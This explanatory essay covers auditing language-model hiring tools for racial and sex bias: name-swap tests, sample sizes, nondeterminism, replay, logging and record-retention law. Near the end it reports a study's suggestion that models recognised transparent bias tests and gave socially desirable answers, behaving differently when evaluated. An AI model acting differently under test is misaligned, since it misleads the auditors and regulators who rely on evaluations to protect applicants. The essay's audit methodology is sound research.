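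Few of the later models would test free of these gaps. Title VII protects white and male applicants too, so an employer who made decisions with a model that had such a gap could be liable whichever group the model favoured.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* attributes the reversal to post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. That is plausible, but the audit can't test it, and the panel includes only one model from 2023. Release date doesn't fully explain the differences between models, since Meta released both Llama models in 2024, and one had the largest gap in favour of Black applicants while the other had almost none.

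### Why a thousand pairs are enough

For a matched test, the number of pairs needed depends on the share that are discordant, $d$, and the size of the gap, $g$. With the same 80 per cent power and 5 per cent risk of a false alarm as before, it is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{g^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.0581}{0.0212^2}\approx 1{,}010$$

About 1,000 pairs would usually be enough to detect the gap in GPT-3.5-turbo. They would produce around 58 discordant pairs, about 40 favouring the white applicant and 18 the Black applicant, which gives a McNemar statistic of 7.6. At the prices Young and Matthews paid, the 2,000 requests would cost less than a dollar.

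The firm with twenty recruiters had a gap of about the same size, and an auditor comparing separate groups of applicants would have needed about 7,100 in each to detect it. Most of the variation in such a comparison is unrelated to race, because some applicants are stronger than others and some jobs are easier to get. Pairing removes that variation. GPT-4o-mini, for example, accepted 48 per cent of applicants, so detecting a 2.12-point gap with separate groups would take about 8,700 applicants in each. But its answers differed in only 3.8 per cent of pairs, so a matched test would need about 660 pairs.

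Pairing helps less with GPT-3.5-turbo because the model accepted nearly everyone, which left less variation to remove. Even a test with separate groups would need only about 2,900 applicants in each.

Pairing also works on human employers, where it takes roughly 2,400 pairs, only a little more than twice as many as for GPT-3.5-turbo. The number varies between models, and GPT-oss-120b, which gave different answers in nearly 12 per cent of pairs, would need about 2,000. The larger advantage of testing a model is that every pair tests the same decision-maker. If Kline and colleagues had spread 2,400 pairs over their 108 companies, each company would have received about 22, far too few to draw conclusions about any one of them.

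The low price can tempt auditors to test the same few cases repeatedly. Young and Matthews wrote six medical cases and put each one to the models many times. But six cases will all lean the same way by luck 3 per cent of the time, which is too often for any result to survive a correction for comparing seven patient identities with white men. They therefore relied mainly on 50 further cases written by a clinician. Gao and his co-authors avoided this problem by using thousands of advertisements.

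#### What a pair shows about one applicant

Counterfactual probing can also show an auditor which applicants a name affected. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected roughly 2,400 Black applicants, but it accepted 953 of those applications, about 40 per cent, under a white name. In the pool of twenty recruiters, race changed the outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of rejected Black applicants, and nobody could tell which ones.

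A discordant pair shows that the answer changed with the name, but it doesn't prove that race was the reason. GPT-3.5-turbo also rejected about 1,900 white applicants, and it accepted 443 of their applications under a Black name. Some of these reversals may come from an odd response to a particular name. Young and Matthews found an example in Gemma 3 12B, which seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. The model rated the pain of patients in the other groups 0.13 points higher than his on a ten-point scale, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

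An auditor investigating one rejection should therefore try many names from each group on the same application. If the model accepts the application under nearly all of the white names and rejects it under nearly all of the Black ones, a quirk of one name can't explain the difference.

### Do other audits agree?

Other name-swap audits have found gaps in both directions, and some have found none.

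The recent audits by Vohra and Ravikiran and by Young and Matthews found little or no bias. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 applications in each field. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the contact gap was 0.2 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. But that figure is an average over five models, so it could easily mask a gap of about a point in one of them. Qwen3.5-397B, one of the five, favoured Black applicants by about that much in the test by Gao and his co-authors.

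Young and Matthews tested how 17 models rated patients' pain and chose painkillers, an area in which doctors have long undertreated patients from racial minorities. Across 1,386 comparisons with white men, they found no difference that was statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons in the study. Six differences were significant under a weaker correction that covered only the comparisons within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients. The evidence on pain ratings is strong, since every difference on the 50 clinician-written cases was smaller than a fifth of a point out of ten. The audit was less precise about opioids and could have missed differences of several percentage points. The choice of model affected treatment far more than the patient's identity did, with the same white male patients getting the high dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending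 on the model.

Gaebler and colleagues found modest gaps in favour of women and minority applicants. They reached the same conclusion with eleven models in the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). One of those models was GPT-3.5, which Gao and colleagues found to favour white men. The results may differ because Gaebler's team used a version of the model from January 2024, while Gao's team dates its version to May 2023. The tasks also differed. Gaebler's team asked for a written assessment and a score out of five for real teachers, while Gao's team asked for a single word about fictitious applicants.

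*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports the largest recent gaps. In a simple hiring test, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Every version of the test included an instruction not to discriminate.

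Other researchers have found models that disadvantage Black applicants. When researchers at the University of Washington had three models rank résumés in 2024, the models preferred white-associated names 85 per cent of the time and never preferred Black men's names to white men's. Jiafu An and colleagues gave models about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned identities. They report in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* that the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

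The wording of a job advertisement can change which group a model favours. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested models that anyone can download and stated each candidate's race outright. The models tended to favour non-white candidates over white ones when an advertisement used inclusive language, and white candidates over non-white ones when it used coded language about cultural fit.

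These audits differ in their models, instructions, applications and names, so nobody can say which difference explains the conflicting results. Someone else's favourable audit of the same model gives an employer little reassurance, because the 12-point gaps appeared after changes that any employer might make in ordinary use.

### A model is only part of a hiring system

All of these researchers wrote their own instructions for the models. As far as Gaebler and colleagues knew, the Texas school district didn't use algorithms to assess applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran say that their results do not certify any deployed system as fair or unfair.

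An employer's cut-off can matter as much as its choice of model. A slight preference for one name changes the outcome only for applicants near the cut-off, so the same model can produce a large gap at one cut-off and a small one at another. In their *Supplemental Material*, Gaebler and colleagues calculated that the score differences they found would produce hiring gaps of a few percentage points, which were largest when only the highest-scoring applicants got through. In the test by Gao and his co-authors, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 per cent of applicants. Few employers could interview that many, and the gap might be quite different at a cut-off they would use.

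In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup tested something closer to a working system. They ranked candidates by how closely the meaning of each résumé matched a job description, a method they describe as representative of modern matching software. They created 100 base candidates for five jobs and added signals of traits such as sex, age and disability. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the researchers' limits. Two measures of the ranking gave borderline results, but one of these was for the neutral résumés, which had no added trait. The résumés were synthetic, so even this test did not examine an employer's live system.

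People may also make the final decision. In a later experiment at the University of Washington, 528 participants chose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Their choices were nearly unbiased when they saw no recommendations, but they largely copied the bias when the recommendations were biased. A test of the model alone can't measure how much a particular employer's staff would copy its bias.

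In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-oss-120b accepted 13 per cent of applicants in the race test and 45 per cent in the sex test, although the instruction was the same and the applicants were similar. No other model's rate differed by more than nine points between the two tests. Something else in the researchers' set-up probably changed, and an employer using GPT-oss-120b could not assume that either result applied to its own system.

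## Whether a model's decision can be run again

Before changing a woman's name to a man's on a rejected application, an auditor should resubmit the application unchanged to see whether the model rejects it again. This test, called a replay, succeeds if the same deployed system returns the same output for the same input. If the model sometimes accepts the unchanged application, then accepting it under a man's name is much weaker evidence that the name affected the decision.

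An employer can lose the original system or input through poor record-keeping. Even if nothing has changed, a model can give a different output when it is run again, which computer scientists call nondeterminism.

### Why the same application can get different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next. The software turns these scores into probabilities and usually picks the next token by a random draw. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, with scores $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, then at temperature $T$

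$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}})/T}}$$

Suppose "yes" scores 0.4 higher than "no" when an application carries a white name, but only 0.2 higher when it carries a Black name. At a temperature of 1, the model accepts the application 60 per cent of the time with the white name and 55 per cent with the Black one. Lowering the temperature makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, and at zero the software always picks it, so both versions are accepted every time. If the employer runs the model at a temperature of 1, an audit at zero would miss discrimination that real applicants face.

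Even at temperature zero, a model's answers can vary because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A provider's server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. An applicant's score can therefore vary slightly with how many other people are using the service at the time.

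Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Rounding changes a token only when the two leading scores are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's choices with and without batching in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* Batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices, all among the 4 per cent where the top two scores were closest. If a model answers with a single word, rounding should therefore affect only borderline applicants. But a model that writes out its reasoning first makes hundreds of choices before it reaches a decision. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that once one token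 differs, the rest of the text usually diverges from the original.

A model's answer to the same request can also change for reasons other than batching. Servers save their work on text they have already processed, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how reusing that work can change an answer even when requests arrive one at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) adds two more causes, request routing and changes in numerical precision, which a customer usually can't see or control.

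A quick check can also give false reassurance. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 8 or 16 changed the scores at more than half of steps when texts were 384 tokens long, but at none when they were 512 tokens long. An auditor who tested only 512-token texts would conclude that the problem didn't exist.

### How much the answers vary

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in hiring by having four models score 572 real CVs against job descriptions, seven times each, without changing anything between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol's verdict on whether a candidate fitted the job differed from its usual one 1.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Luna's 5.6 per cent.

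Shortlists were much less stable. The researchers ranked the 41 to 65 candidates for each job and took the top five as the shortlist. On average, a run left out 18 per cent of the candidates on GPT-6.1 Sol's usual shortlist and 30 per cent of those on GPT-6 Luna's. Many candidates near the cut-off had equal or nearly equal scores, so a trivial change could move one of them out of the top five.

How often repeated runs disagree also depends on the screening procedure. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) ran 191 deliberately borderline applications three times each. When GPT-5.5 judged each application in a single step, the outcome varied between runs for only two, but hardly any passed at all. With a lower cut-off that let more through, the outcome varied for 15. When two copies of the model argued the case, one for the employer and one for the candidate, it varied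 for 28 (15 per cent).

Customers often have no setting that would stop a model from changing its verdict when the same request is run again. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested fourteen commercial services. Eight rejected a temperature of zero, the setting that reduces randomness, and four more accepted it but ignored it. Suzuki sent each service 70 requests, five times on each of two days, asking whether documents met a regulatory requirement, a task that resembles checking a CV against a job description. Twelve of the fourteen services changed their verdict on at least one request. The least consistent, GPT-6 Luna through Microsoft's Azure, did so on 18 of the 70 within a single day.

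A newer model can be less repeatable than an older one. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes a system that graded the same 23 students' work five times. The system gave 65 per cent of students the same total every time with GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of zero, but only 13 per cent with GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1.

Engineers can remove the variation if they control the server. Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Suzuki, whose company built such a deterministic system, served the open model Gemma 4 31B in the same way and got 700 identical outputs out of 700 over two days. When eight senders used the server at once, this method made the run 18 per cent longer. Without it, the verdict changed on 5 of the 70 requests.

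The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. Gond and colleagues found that a single request needing a deterministic answer could slow ten others in its batch, cutting total output by 56 per cent. To reduce this slowdown, they propose generating text at normal speed and then rechecking only the requests that need a deterministic answer. In January 2026 they said deterministic serving was used mainly for debugging and verification. It also seems well suited to hiring, since few applicants would notice if screening took a fifth longer.

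Ul Haq and colleagues also tested two specialised "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of options and write no text, and found that their verdicts hardly varied. One of them, JEV, changed its verdict 0.7 per cent of the time. The other, Laya, never did, but it was barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. Adding a single line with a name or a demographic trait to a CV also pushed between 12 and 24 per cent of Laya's shortlisted candidates out of the top five, whichever group the line suggested. An auditor can therefore reproduce Laya's decisions exactly, but those decisions can still change after a small edit to a CV.

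### People are inconsistent too

Without the model, a pool of twenty recruiters would make the decisions, and professionals often disagree about identical cases. In a 1974 study for the Federal Judicial Center, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 US federal judges the same files on 20 defendants. In one extortion case, the proposed sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine.

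The same person can also reach different conclusions on different days. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on some of the same fingerprints after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89 per cent of their match decisions and 90 per cent of their non-match decisions.

A model that departs from its usual verdict 2 to 6 per cent of the time looks fairly consistent beside these figures, but the tasks are too different for a precise comparison. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) uses three language models to imitate disagreement between recruiters, and the models reached different final judgments on 39 per cent of résumés. This suggests that replacing one model with another could change far more decisions than rerunning the same one, though it is not direct evidence about people.

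With a single model, only the variation between runs remains, and an auditor can measure that by running the model again.

### What randomness leaves visible

Random variation doesn't hide discrimination from an auditor who can run the model often enough. Take the application that the model accepts 60 per cent of the time under a white name and 55 per cent under a Black name. With 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the number of runs needed for each version is about

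$$n=\frac{7.84\times[(0.60\times0.40)+(0.55\times0.45)]}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}530$$

That makes 3,060 runs, which would cost about $2.40 on GPT-6 Luna or $30 on GPT-6.1 Sol at the prices Ul Haq and colleagues paid. The result is for one real application, not an average over many.

Small gaps take more runs to detect when a model's scores vary from run to run. When Ul Haq and colleagues changed names and stated traits, JEV's scores moved by at most 0.37 points out of 100, yet many of these differences were statistically significant because its scores vary so little between runs. GPT-6 Luna's estimated gaps were about as large, but none was significant, since its scores varied eight times as much. If that variation were the only source of error, matching JEV's precision would take about 64 times as many runs. So "no significant bias" from a single run of a noisy model may only mean that the auditor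 ran it too few times.

### What it hides about one applicant

Even if an auditor knows exactly what share of Black and white applicants a model accepts, those rates don't show whether a particular Black applicant it rejected would have been accepted with a white-sounding name.

Imagine 100 occasions on which the model could have judged her application, and suppose that each occasion has a definite result under either name. The model would accept the white version on 60 of them and the Black version on 55. These totals fit very different patterns:

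| Result on each occasion | Smallest effect | Unrelated results | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions accepted | 55 | 33 | 15 |
| Only the white version accepted | 5 | 27 | 45 |
| Only the Black version accepted | 0 | 22 | 40 |
| Both versions rejected | 40 | 18 | 0 |
| Share of Black rejections that a white name would have reversed | 11% | 60% | 100% |

In every column, the model accepts the white name 60 times and the Black name 55 times. It rejects the Black version 45 times, and a white name would have reversed 5, 27 or all 45 of those rejections, depending on the column.

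In general, let $p_w$ and $p_b$ be the acceptance rates. The two versions can both succeed on at most a share $p_b$ of occasions, if $p_b$ is the lower rate, so the white version must succeed alone on at least $p_w-p_b$. It can't succeed alone more often than it succeeds at all, or more often than the Black version fails. Dividing by the share of occasions on which the Black version fails gives

$$\frac{p_w-p_b}{1-p_b}\;\leq\;P(\text{white name accepted}\mid\text{Black name rejected})\;\leq\;\frac{\min(p_w,\,1-p_b)}{1-p_b}$$

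For rates of 60 and 55 per cent, the limits are 0.05/0.45, or 11 per cent, and 0.45/0.45, or 100 per cent. More runs would measure the two rates more precisely but would not bring the limits closer together. The lower limit is correct if a Black name never helps anyone, which the earlier calculation for the twenty recruiters also assumed.

The auditor also cannot settle the matter by running each version once more. If the runs are independent, the white and Black versions will get different answers 49 per cent of the time, but two runs of the same Black version will differ 49.5 per cent of the time. Different answers for one white and Black pair are therefore no sign that such a model discriminates.

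This weakens some of the individual findings in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which treats every decision at a temperature of zero as deterministic. GPT-3.5-turbo's overall gap still holds, because random variation would add about as many pairs favoring the white name as the Black name. But some of the 953 applications that succeeded only under a white name might also have succeeded under the Black name on another try. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge the problem in their own audit, where they could not control the randomness that two of the services added.

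Nondeterminism is a serious obstacle when an applicant is near the borderline, but a minor one when the name has a large effect. Suppose a model accepts an application 98 per cent of the time under a white name and 5 per cent under a Black one. If it rejects the application under the Black name, the probability that the same application would have been accepted under the white name is between 98 and 100 per cent. If the model always accepts one version and always rejects the other, there is no uncertainty.

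### What a fixed seed settles

Software generates its random draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. An employer who records the seed and runs the model deterministically can reproduce the original rejection exactly. But if an auditor changes the applicant's name and keeps the seed, the result may not show what would have happened under that name.

Whether a white name would have reversed a rejection depends on how the software uses its random draws. Suppose it draws a number between 0 and 1 and accepts if the number is below the probability of "yes", which is 0.60 for the white version and 0.55 for the Black version. The outcomes differ only when the draw falls between 0.55 and 0.60, so a white name would have reversed 11 per cent of the Black version's rejections. Now suppose different software treats the white version the same way but puts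 "no" first for the Black version, rejecting it below 0.45 and accepting it above. Every draw that rejects the Black version would have accepted the white one, so the figure becomes 100 per cent. Both programs accept the white version 60 per cent of the time and the Black version 55 per cent of the time.

This could happen by accident if a program always put the more likely answer first, because the order would switch whenever a name moved the probability of "yes" across 50 per cent.

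Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, make the same point about text in general, that many sampling methods fit the same probabilities and each can imply a different answer about what would have happened. They propose a method that adds random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise stays fixed while the input changes, the original choice persists unless another token has become more likely relative to it. For a one-word "yes" or "no", this method always gives the lower limit, 11 per cent in the example, because raising the probability of "yes" can never turn a "yes" into a "no".

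That is a reasonable way to define the counterfactual. But if the employer's system used another method, an expert who adopts this one afterward is making a choice that also determines the answer. Chatzi and colleagues also warn that reusing a seed is not enough when the two texts differ in length, because the random draws no longer line up. This could happen when a model writes a longer assessment of one version before giving its decision.

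With a recorded seed, an auditor can establish what the employer's software would have done on that occasion. But a single pair of applications with different outcomes can't show that race was the reason, so the auditor still needs to run both versions under many seeds and report the two acceptance rates.

### Keeping the same system

All of this assumes the auditor has the system that made the original decision. An applicant rejected in March may not find a lawyer until the autumn. By then the vendor may have replaced the model, and the employer may have rewritten the model's instructions or moved the cut-off. The direction of the racial gap has changed between model generations, so a test of the replacement could show a gap in the opposite direction from the original model's.

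Suzuki notes that providers retire hosted models on a few months' notice, and models have also changed behaviour while keeping the same name. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on each request all day, then changed its verdict on one or two requests the next day. An employer can watch for such changes by submitting the same set of applications every day, but only the provider can restore the old version.

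A model's name doesn't fully identify it either. Suzuki sent the same requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 through its developer, Anthropic, and through Amazon. The full text of the response varied between runs on 31 of 70 requests through Anthropic and on 2 through Amazon. Even with a deterministic open model, switching to another type of graphics processor changed the verdict on 30 of 650 identical requests.

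An employer who runs an open model on its own machines can archive the model file, the software and the settings. Most employers who rent a model can't do this, so they depend on the provider's willingness to preserve the model. Kleinberg and colleagues' proposal that firms store every component would have to apply to the provider as well as the employer.

### Keeping the same input

A model's input includes more than the applicant's CV. The software may extract text from a scanned page, look up the job's requirements and insert both into a long set of instructions. Hydari and Iqbal point out that if any of this changes, a rerun doesn't repeat the original request. They recommend saving the complete text the model received.

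Steps that seem mechanical can also vary. When Suzuki processed sixteen documents at once without special safeguards, the software read 13 of 42 documents containing scanned pages differently from before. Rebuilding a standard search index from the same data changed the results of 3 of 33 searches. The software could misread an applicant's file and drop a qualification, and an auditor could not tell from the original PDF alone.

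A decision is also harder to run again if the employer ranks applicants and interviews the top five, because each applicant's result then depends on everyone else's scores. When Ul Haq and colleagues changed the name on a CV, they put the new version back into the original pool and kept every other candidate's score the same. An auditor can do that only if the employer has kept the whole pool's scores.

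Some screening systems are agents, which can take actions such as searching the web before they decide. A replay can reuse the saved search results. Counterfactual probing, such as changing the applicant's name, is harder because a search for the new name would return different results. A fictitious white applicant has no professional profile or published work, so a live search might make him look worse than the real Black applicant. Giving him the real applicant's search results avoids this problem, but the test then misses any discrimination that came from the search itself.

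### When a person has the last word

Many employers let a recruiter override the model. Kleinberg and colleagues see an advantage in such mixed systems, because with proper regulation an investigator can find the exact cases in which a person overruled the algorithm.

Suppose the model recommends 200 white and 200 Black applicants for interview, and recruiters then remove 10 of the white applicants and 20 of the Black ones, leaving 190 and 180. If the employer has recorded both steps, an investigator knows that the difference of 10 came from the recruiters, and which 30 decisions to examine. Without the model's recommendations, the investigator would see only the final totals.

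The investigator can find those decisions but can't rerun them, and so has to go back to asking recruiters for their reasons or comparing outcomes statistically. With only 30 decisions, a difference this large between the two removal rates would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The recruiters may also have had good reasons that the records don't mention.

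An investigator also needs records of cases where the recruiter agreed with the model. A recruiter who accepts every recommendation without opening the files could make the same final decisions as one who reads all the applications first, but the first leaves the decisions to the model, while the second may be exercising independent judgment. To tell them apart, the investigator needs to know what each recruiter saw and whether they formed a view before or after seeing the score.

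### What a usable log contains

The employer has to save the evidence when it makes the decision, because it can't know which applicants will later complain. For each applicant, a usable log would contain:

- the application as the applicant sent it, and the text that the software extracted from it;
- everything the model received, including its instructions, the job description and any retrieved documents or search results;
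- the exact model version and the service that supplied it, with the temperature, seed and other settings;
- the model's full response and any score, as well as the final verdict;
- the cut-off, and the scores of the other applicants if they were competing for a limited number of places;
- what any human reviewer saw and decided, and when.

If the employer runs its own model, it should also keep the model file, the serving software and its settings, and a record of the processor type. Suzuki found that the way the server divided long requests could change results even in deterministic mode. A hash, or digital fingerprint, of each item lets an auditor check later that nobody has altered it.

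A log can't guarantee that a nondeterministic service will give the same output when a request is run again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool for investigating failures by AI agents. The tool records the model's original output, reruns the request and reports how often the new action matches the old one. An employment auditor could rerun a rejected application in the same way. If the unchanged application is rejected in 97 of 100 reruns, the rejection was typical of the system, but if it is rejected in only 45, the applicant was partly unlucky. The auditor should report that before drawing any conclusion from reruns with a different name on the application.

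### How long the law requires records to last

A US federal regulation under Title VII requires private employers to keep application forms and other hiring records for one year. If an applicant files a charge of discrimination, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends. The rule predates language models and doesn't list prompts, model versions or seeds.

California's rules are more specific. Since 1 October 2025, the state's Civil Rights Council has required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years. This covers the system's inputs and outputs, as well as data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. That should include applications, scores and outcomes, and arguably the prompts. But the definition concerns data, and it doesn't clearly require anyone to keep a working copy of the model. An expert may therefore be able to analyse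 outcomes from the records long after it has become impossible to run the decisions again.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. It will require these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers and employers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies the minimum that logs must contain for certain biometric systems, but not for hiring tools. A hiring log might therefore satisfy the Act without containing everything needed to run the decision again.

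These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley, another law firm, confirms that the delay covers systems used in employment decisions. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include the logging rules. Software already on the market by the new date will generally be exempt from them until its design changes significantly.

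Six months is also short compared with the time some applicants have to sue. In France, a victim of employment discrimination can sue up to five years after discovering it. Unless another law requires longer storage, an employer could lawfully delete the logs more than four years before that deadline.

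## When the test itself changes the answer

An audit can mislead if the decision-maker treats a test differently from a real application, even when the auditor has kept the whole system and every input. Researchers who test human decision-makers have argued about this problem since the 1990s, and some of their remedies also work for models.

### Testers who expect discrimination

A paired test is fair only if the two testers are alike apart from the protected trait. Bertrand and Duflo (2016) describe in *Field Experiments on Discrimination* how researchers matched testers on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, then trained them for several days to interview the same way. Some differences always remain, as Heckman and Siegelman pointed out in 1993. Neumark explains in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that even a minor difference can matter a great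 deal because the researchers have made the testers equal on so much else.

Training can also shape what testers expect. In well-known studies by the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, trainers told testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States". A tester who expects a cold reception may seem guarded and be treated coldly as a result. Testers also have less reason than real applicants to hide their expectations, because they don't need the job.

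Having testers take turns at presenting a trait can solve the matching problem, but only for traits they can feign, such as a criminal record, and not for race. In a 2003 study, Pager paired testers of the same race and had them take turns playing the ex-convict, so that any difference in manner cancelled out. Employers called back 34 per cent of white testers who reported no record and 17 per cent of those who reported one.

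### What written applications leave unsolved

A correspondence study uses no testers, so their manners and expectations can't affect the result. But another of Heckman and Siegelman's objections applies even when the two applications are identical on paper. An employer must guess at the qualities a résumé leaves out, and may think they vary more in one group than in another.

In the model that Neumark sets out, an employer interviews anyone whose expected productivity clears a bar $c$. Let $q$ be the quality that the résumé shows, $\gamma$ any penalty for the applicant's race, and $\sigma$ the spread of what the résumé does not show. Then

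$$P(\text{interview})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{q+\gamma-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose there is no racial penalty, but the spread is 1.25 for white applicants and 1 for Black ones. If the researchers' résumés fall one point short of the bar, the employer interviews 21 per cent of white applicants and 16 per cent of Black ones. If the résumés are one point above it, the figures are 79 and 84 per cent. The same employer seems to favour white applicants in one study and Black applicants in the other. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, concluded that such tests can find discrimination where none exists and disguise it where it does.

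Neumark proposes varying the quality of the résumés, which lets researchers estimate the two spreads and correct for them. The objection matters more to economists than to a rejected applicant, because an employer who treats identical résumés differently based on assumptions about racial groups may be breaking the law anyway. But the objection does mean that the measured gap depends on how good the invented applicants are. An auditor of a model can avoid this problem by using the employer's real applicants.

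Fictitious applicants can also affect one another's results. If researchers send two white and two Black applications to a job, each Black applicant is sent alongside two white applicants, while each white applicant is sent alongside only one. Phillips (2017), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities Are Present?*, pooled seven experiments and found that improving one application also increased replies to the others, by 31 per cent of the benefit to the improved one. An employer who sees a few weak applications may, for example, reject the whole batch and advertise again. Black applicants in a matched study therefore benefit from being sent alongside more white applicants, so the study understates discrimination. On one set of assumptions, correcting for this raises measured racial discrimination by 19 per cent on average.

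The people being tested may also notice the test. *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* reports an experiment in which sending more than one application from an uncommon minority group gave the study away, which reduced the measured discrimination. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2018) discuss the further worry that fake résumés harm later research and real job seekers whose résumés look similar.

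A model that judges one application per request normally receives no information about rival applicants or earlier tests. It could still recognise a test from the text of the request, for example if developers have trained it on similar tests.

### Opposite answers from the same models

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found that a test's format can change its result. Fourteen models judged 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, which carried names suggesting the claimant's race and sex. In one task, a model rated a single appeal from 1 to 5. In the others, it ranked several appeals or divided $10,000 among them.

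When the models rated appeals one at a time, they slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants over white ones, by 0.05 to 0.09 points. When they ranked appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants an average of 0.067 places below white claimants, or one place in every fifteen rankings, and placed Black claimants level with white ones. These effects are small, but an auditor who used ratings and another who used rankings could have reported opposite biases for Asian claimants in the same models.

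Lukk also presented the money task in two ways. Transparent bundles repeated one appeal under several names, which made the purpose obvious, while disguised bundles gave each name a different story. The typical model gave everyone the same amount in every transparent bundle, but in only 2 per cent of the disguised bundles that varied race. The average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 in transparent bundles to $121 in disguised ones. If four people are sharing $10,000, a $121 gap is about 5 per cent of an equal share.

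Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the transparent bundles as tests and given the socially desirable answer, but allows that equal shares may simply be the right answer to equal appeals. The $121 may also be partly due to chance, because it averages the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so chance differences can't cancel out. A model that splits the money equally has no chance differences, but once the stories vary, even an unbiased model will show some gap. If the standard error of each model's gap were $150, a set of unbiased models would average about $120. Repeating the disguised test with names from a single racial group would show how much of the $121 was chance.

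### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran added that kind of control when they tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. Their five models answered 40,726 requests, most about job applications, loan applications or emergency patients. The models gave a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four applications with ties allowed.

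The researchers disguised a ranking test by giving the four names to four applications of different quality and rotating the names among them. The table shows a simple version.

| Bundle | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, strongest | Black, second best | Hispanic, third best | Asian, weakest |
| 2 | Hispanic, second best | Asian, strongest | White, weakest | Black, third best |
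| 3 | Asian, third best | Hispanic, weakest | Black, strongest | White, second best |
| 4 | Black, weakest | White, third best | Asian, second best | Hispanic, strongest |

No single bundle looks like a test of race, but across the four bundles, each group appears once in every position and once at every level of quality. A fair model should therefore give all the groups the same average rank. A placebo version used the same scheme with names from only one group, so any gap there had to be due to chance.

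The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Black job applicants were rated 0.047 points higher than white ones, about half Lukk's figure, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The result for loans was almost the same. Each result would be significant without the correction, so a slight advantage for Black applicants in ratings is still quite possible.

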